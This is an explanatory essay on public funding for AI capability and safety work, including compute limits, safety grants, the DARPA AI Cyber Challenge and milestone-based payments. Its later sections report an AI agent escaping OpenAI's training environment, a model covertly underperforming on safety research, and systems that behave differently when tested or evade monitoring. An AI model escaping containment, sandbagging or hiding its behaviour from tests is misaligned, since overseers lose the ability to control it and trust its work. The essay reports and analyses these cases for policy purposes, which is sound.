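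In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes letting companies develop advanced AI and letting the whole world buy shares in them. The host government would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. Foreign governments, including rivals, could buy shares, perhaps up to 20 per cent for each country. Rivals that stood to profit would have less reason to race or to attack.

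Bostrom argues that this would also be fairer than an American state project. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything. If Americans, who are 4.2 per cent of the world's population, shared all the benefits equally and nobody else received any, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for the world's shareholdings today is 0.90 to 0.92.

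Owning shares in a company does not guarantee control of it. In Bostrom's example, ordinary shares carry one vote each and founders' shares carry 1,000, so if founders' shares made up 1 per cent of the total, they would carry 91 per cent of the votes. A rival state might also doubt that Washington would keep its promise once the company had built a decisive weapon. Bostrom suggests placing some data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them if Washington broke its word.

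Hastings-Woodhouse asks how the American government could centralise AGI development more safely, but takes no position on whether it should. She recommends seven features, including a technically qualified board with legal power to block the training of a new model, a separate team to estimate the risk of catastrophe, protected channels for staff who disagree, and rules for stopping work in an emergency.

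Staff would report on dangerous abilities at regular intervals, whenever one appeared, and each time effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a set factor. For their own tests, OpenAI had chosen a factor of two, Anthropic four and Google DeepMind six. If effective compute grew a hundredfold, these rules would trigger six rounds of tests at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind.

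For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse points to a system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, it cut the time that critical messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. But acting on a warning may be harder than delivering it quickly. Rotblat's colleagues had the same information he did and kept working, and a board that Congress created to win a race would find it hard to call the race off. The board's power to stop the project would be more effective if Congress set the conditions for using it before the project began.

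### Limits instead of a sprint

The Genesis Mission, the closest thing to a national AI project in the United States, mostly applies AI to other sciences. Aschenbrenner's forecast could still come true, since it runs to 2028, but some of the companies he expected the government to merge have proposed ways to slow AI development.

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They still want to build more capable AI, but with shared limits on how far it may surpass people. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that in September an AI agent broke out of the closed environment OpenAI was using to train it, and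 that the company paused training and testing of its strongest models. The company said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, which is why it wants rules that apply to everyone.

OpenAI suggests perplexity as a yardstick, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. If that probability rises to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. Both measure performance in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for doing them well.

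Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published his company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he thinks loss has serious faults as the basis for a limit. The Chinese news site Phoenix describes three of these faults in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) ("Anthropic responds to the idea of an AI speed limit").

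First, loss doesn't measure what models learn in the second stage. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the more capable model.

Developers could also make a model's loss look worse without making the model less useful. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a company could build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would be bad at predicting ordinary text, so it could stay within a perplexity limit. They support such a limit as one measure among several, but think other ways of slowing AI would work better.

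Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce AI that doesn't do what people intend. Anthropic has found evidence that faulty training tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track how capable models are once fully trained, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

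One estimate suggests that a limit might roughly halve the pace of progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied models whose weights anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, ability still rose 52 per cent as fast as among the best models overall, with a likely range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same holds for the leading companies' private models, progress that now takes 12 months would take about 23 under a fixed limit. The delay could be shorter, because companies would put more effort into kinds of training the limit did not cover.

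Constantin notes that OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one broke it. A government could check, but other countries would have little reason to trust it if it was also racing to build AGI.

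## Can the same funding speed up safety first?

The same funding can speed up safety work, but prizes and purchase promises suit only safety problems that have a clear test. Repairing software flaws is one such problem, and an American competition produced automatic repair systems within two years. Nobody can yet specify what would make a highly capable AI system safe, so governments pay for research on that problem mainly through grants. These grants are small compared with public spending on AI capability, and most are too recent to have shown results.

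### Changing the order of inventions

OpenAI's proposed limits would gain time for safety by holding back capability. A government can also try to speed up protective technologies. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) proposes that funders and regulators influence which technologies arrive first, by delaying those that increase risk and advancing those that reduce it. The paper adapts the idea from Nick Bostrom, who had applied it to advanced AI.

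Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish three kinds of protective technology. A safety technology makes the dangerous technology itself safer, as carbon capture does for a coal power station. A defensive technology reduces the harm without changing the dangerous technology, as a vaccine would against a potential engineered virus. A substitute provides the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal.

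The approach works only if funders can predict what a technology will do and can change when it arrives. Sandberg, one of the five co-authors, gives an example of failed prediction in a later chapter, *Differential Technology Development*. In the 1960s Soviet officials saw no military value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that reflect little radar, so they let him publish it. American engineers then used it to design a stealth bomber. It was easier to foresee that a large quantum computer could break most of today's encryption, and cryptographers are already replacing the vulnerable methods.

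Sandberg also points out that a ban fails if one country or company ignores it, whereas a protective technology needs only one willing funder. That is an advantage when governments disagree about how dangerous AI is.

### Safety work that makes AI more capable

Much safety research also makes AI more useful, which can make dangerous AI arrive sooner. In 2022 OpenAI trained language models on people's ratings of their answers, partly so that the models would follow instructions and produce less harmful text. Raters preferred the answers of one such model to those of a model more than 100 times its size that hadn't been trained this way. The method made AI easier to direct and helped turn language models into a product that hundreds of millions of people wanted.

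Companies that make DNA can screen orders to check whether a customer has ordered part of a dangerous virus. Better screening would make it harder to misuse an AI model that designs viruses, without making any model more capable. Screening also earns little money, so public funding is more likely to pay for work that would not happen otherwise.

A funder should therefore consider how long a danger would exist before its safeguard. Suppose a dangerous capability is five years away and its safeguard eight, a gap of 36 months. One project would bring the safeguard forward by 12 months but also the capability by 9, leaving a gap of 33 months. Another would bring the safeguard forward by 6 months without affecting the capability, leaving a gap of 30 months. The second project is better, even though the first brings the safeguard forward twice as far.

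The distinction is hardest to draw when researchers need very capable models to study. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) proposed that the US government spend several billion dollars training models far more powerful than companies could then afford. The government would keep them in data centres cut off from the internet, where researchers could look for deception and other dangerous behaviour years before such models reached the market. The proposal acknowledged that one of the models might be an uncontrollable superintelligence, so the project would have created the danger sooner in order to study it sooner.

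### Two goals and three questions

Capability suits pull funding because funders can test it fairly easily, for example by counting how many programming tasks a model completes. Customers also already provide a huge reward for it. Clancy and colleagues note that safety is harder to specify. The table applies their three questions to the broad goal of safety and to a narrower one.

| | A safe AI system | Finding and repairing software flaws |
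|---|---|---|
| Can officials state the problem? | Yes | Yes |
| Can they specify a solution? | No | Mostly: the repaired program must resist the attack and still work |
| Can they identify capable teams? | Partly, from past research, but most methods are unproven | Not reliably, since strong teams come from universities, small firms and hacking contests |
| Instruments that fit | DARPA-type programmes, research contracts and joint ventures, or a prize for the best entry | Prizes for a set target, milestone payments, purchase commitments and payments per repair |

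The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has turned the broad goal into research questions. In *Our priority research areas*, it asks how to stop AI systems that attempt dangerous actions from carrying them out, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. These questions are clear enough for a call for proposals, but they do not define what would count as an answer.

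More testing does not fully solve the problem. If a system passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than about 0.3 per cent of the time. If it carries out a million tasks a day, it could still fail up to 3,000 times a day. This estimate assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the system does not behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

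It is much easier to verify that a system has failed than that it is safe, so a government can pay people who show that a supposedly safe system will do something dangerous. AI companies already pay people who find ways around their safeguards. This kind of pull funding does not require a definition of a safe system, but it finds only failures that somebody can already produce.

### Grants for AI safety

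Most public money for the broad goal is push funding. The table shows some of the main British and American programmes.

| Programme | Money | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute | Over £27 million, partly private | More than 60 projects chosen in the first round |
| Systemic safety grants, from the same institute | Up to £4 million | 20 projects chosen |
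| Safeguarded AI, from Britain's agency ARIA | £59 million | Teams at work on mathematical guarantees |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, from the US National Science Foundation | $20 million, partly from philanthropists | First awards of $10.9 million in 2023 |
| Extra money for the UK AI Security Institute | £120 million | Announced in October 2026 |

The Alignment Project funds research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. It gives grants of £50,000 to £1 million, along with computing power and advice from the institute's scientists. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (February 2026). Microsoft, Anthropic and several charities also support the project. Company money makes the fund bigger, but researchers who hope for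 more of it may hesitate to criticise those companies' products.

In February the UK government promised a second round of grants for that summer. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* later told applicants that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Such changes make it risky for young scientists to move into AI safety, just as the surge and slowdown in American medical research funding made it risky to enter that field.

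Applicants to the institute's *AISI Challenge Fund*, which offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project, must propose research that would not happen without the grant. This rule is sensible but hard to enforce, because every applicant has a reason to say their research qualifies. The institute's systemic safety grants, described in *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*, fund ways to protect hospitals, financial markets and other essential services from AI failures.

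The Safeguarded AI programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), an agency that resembles DARPA, aims for AI systems that come with a mathematical guarantee that they will stay within set limits. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams working on formal verification, which means proving that a program meets its specification. If the approach works, push funding would have made pull funding possible, because officials could specify a solution by asking for a proof. But a proof covers only what is included in its model of the world. For example, a proof that an AI system will keep a power grid stable is of little use if the model leaves out the fault that causes a blackout.

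None of these programmes has yet been shown to have made advanced AI safer. The Alignment Project awarded its first grants only in February 2026. Medical grants often took more than ten years to lead to a patented product, and a similar delay in AI safety would be too long if much more capable AI arrives within a few years.

### How the sums compare

The safety funding in the table, excluding the small systemic safety grants, totals about $295 million. If governments spent it all in one year, it would equal 1.3 per cent of the $22.3 billion a year estimated earlier for the main public AI programmes. Much of it will be spread over several years, so the yearly figure for the safety programmes is lower. The comparison leaves out the institute's existing budget and safety programmes in other countries. Many of the main public AI programmes also pay for applying AI to science rather than for making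 AI more capable.

Britain's budget plans of October 2026, by contrast, give £415 million in AI funding to security and £206 million to everything else, by the count in EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). The £206 million includes £60 million for investment in British AI companies, £60 million for research and procurement, and a £15 million challenge prize.

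Most of the security money pays for defensive technology. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) sets aside £165 million for protection against biological threats and £130 million for cyber defence. Only the £120 million for the AI Security Institute mainly funds research on the risks of AI systems themselves. Defensive projects may be the better use of public money where officials can measure progress, but they would not make AI systems easier to control.

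### The AI Cyber Challenge

The best evidence for pull funding in this area comes from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws in widely used software without human help. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the systems in the final ran for about 143 hours on real programs, such as the network tool Wireshark, in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. The organisers wrote most of these flaws by hand so that AI models could not have learned the answers in training.

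A system earned up to 2 points for proving that it had found a flaw, which it did by producing an input that made the program misbehave. It earned up to 6 for a repair that fixed the flaw and left the program working. Slow answers earned less, and teams that submitted many wrong answers lost points. Giving three times as much for a repair was a simple form of differential technology development, since attackers want to find flaws but have no use for repairing them.

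The organisers changed one rule after the semifinal. Until then, a team could earn points for a repair only if it had also produced an input that triggered the flaw. This disadvantaged systems that were good at repairs but poor at finding flaws. In the final, they tested each repair against inputs from all the teams, so a repair that blocked only its own team's attack could fail.

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
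|---|---|---|
| Teams | 42 | 7 |
| Planted flaws found | 37% | 86% (54 of 63) |
| Planted flaws repaired | 25% | 68% (43 of 63) |
| Prizes | $2 million for each of the top seven | $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million |

The results come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), and the semifinal prizes from a DARPA announcement (2024). The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and repaired 11. The competition included some push funding too. DARPA gave seven small businesses $1 million each to help them compete, and AI companies donated credits for using their models.

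DARPA reported an average cost of $152 per task, but its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any success as a task, not just a repair. Even a correct judgement on somebody else's bug report counts. The seven teams spent $359,000 on computing and AI models in the final and together repaired 43 planted flaws and 11 real ones, at about $6,600 per flaw. This overstates what one system would cost, because several teams often repaired the same flaw, but it leaves out the cost of building the systems. The prizes alone came to $22.5 million, more than 60 times what the teams spent in the final.

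It is unclear how much of the improvement between the two rounds came from the prize, because AI companies released much better models that year and the teams used them. A minister quoted in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) said that AI tools had found 500 previously unknown flaws in parts of the British public sector by October 2026. Companies would probably have built good flaw-finding tools without DARPA. The prize more plausibly sped up automatic repair and made it freely available, since all seven finalists agreed to publish their systems' code.

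Publishing the code also helps attackers, who can use the same systems to find flaws that nobody has repaired yet. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, suggests that skills such as detecting attacks and strengthening software may help defenders more than attackers. The company offers researchers up to $50,000 in computing credits to test such ideas. Defenders benefit only if they install the repairs, so DARPA and its partner agency added $1.4 million for teams that got their technology into important software.

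### Promises to buy safety

None of the programmes above promises to buy a safety tool that does not exist yet, but a government could make such a promise where the result is easy to check. It might offer £5,000 for every automatic repair that a software project's maintainers accept, up to 10,000 repairs, or £50 million in total. To stop people from planting flaws and then repairing them, it could pay only for repairs to flaws that existed before the announcement.

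Governments can also set conditions on how the AI they buy behaves. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. But such terms may be vague enough to let officials reject a supplier they dislike.

A buyer may even want fewer limits than the seller. In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, the department moved to label the company a risk to the military supply chain, and Anthropic sued. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the department and said it contained similar limits.

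The supply-chain label was a bigger threat to Anthropic than losing its small defence contract, because the company could also lose business with other military suppliers. Governments therefore have more influence over AI companies than their spending suggests, but they can use that influence to weaken safeguards as well as strengthen them.

### What could go wrong

A reward for passing a safety test can make the test less informative. Suppose 10 out of 100 AI systems are safe, and all 10 pass a test, along with 9 of the 90 unsafe ones. About half of the 19 systems that pass are safe. If money then depends on the result, and developers adjust their systems until half of the unsafe ones pass, 55 systems pass and fewer than one in five of them is safe.

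The Cyber Challenge suggests a partial remedy, judging each entry by attacks its makers have not seen. A government could pay one group to build a safeguard and another to keep trying new attacks on it. This works better for software repairs than for an AI system that may behave well until it has more power or freedom than any test can give it.

Safety funding could also make politicians more willing to speed up capability. If a grant brings a safeguard forward by six months but helps win support for a programme that brings the danger forward by a year, the gap between the danger and the safeguard grows by six months. Nobody has measured how often this happens. This is a bigger concern for a state crash programme, which might not go ahead without a reassuring safety budget, than for private AI development, which continues whether or not governments fund safety.

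Money may also buy less safety research as AI does more of the work. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when they were presented as safety research and about 16 per cent when they were presented as capability research. At those rates, a safety laboratory would have to pay for 1.6 times as many attempts to complete the same number of items.

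### Making capability money wait for safety

A government that funds both capability and safety could release money for capability only after the recipient reaches a safety milestone. Suppose it promises an AI developer $1 billion for computing power, in four payments of $250 million. Before each payment, professional hackers must try and fail to steal the developer's model, and the developer's monitoring system must catch at least 95 per cent of the sabotage attempts that testers plant. If the developer misses a milestone, that payment goes to safety research instead.

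Governments can enforce such terms, as NASA did when it dropped Rocketplane Kistler. But NASA's milestones were part of building the rocket, so companies had to reach them anyway. A safety milestone may require work that the developer would prefer to skip.

The payment therefore has to exceed the cost of meeting the condition. Suppose the safety work costs $50 million and delays a product by five weeks. If the product earns $20 million a week, the total cost is $150 million, and a payment of $250 million is enough. If it earns $200 million a week, the delay alone costs $1 billion, and the developer will turn the money down. The scheme suits public laboratories, start-ups and contests such as South Korea's, which already reviews its teams every six months. The largest companies would care more about federal land or a faster connection to the power grid than about the payment.

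Developers that refuse the money would not have to meet its conditions. If a funded developer slows down to meet its milestones and a less careful rival does not, the rival may take the lead. A law or agreement that applies the same milestones to everyone would avoid this, but the government would then be relying more on regulation than on funding.

Someone independent of both the developer and the funding agency has to judge the results, because officials who want the programme to succeed will be tempted to waive a missed milestone. The milestones must be demanding but achievable, and the government needs to set them before it is under pressure to pay. It also needs to hold the money in a fund that does not expire at the end of the budget year, or a delay for safety could cancel the project.

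Sandberg notes that researchers usually resist threats to their existing funding but welcome new money. Officials would therefore find it easier to attach safety milestones to a new programme, before anyone depends on its payments.
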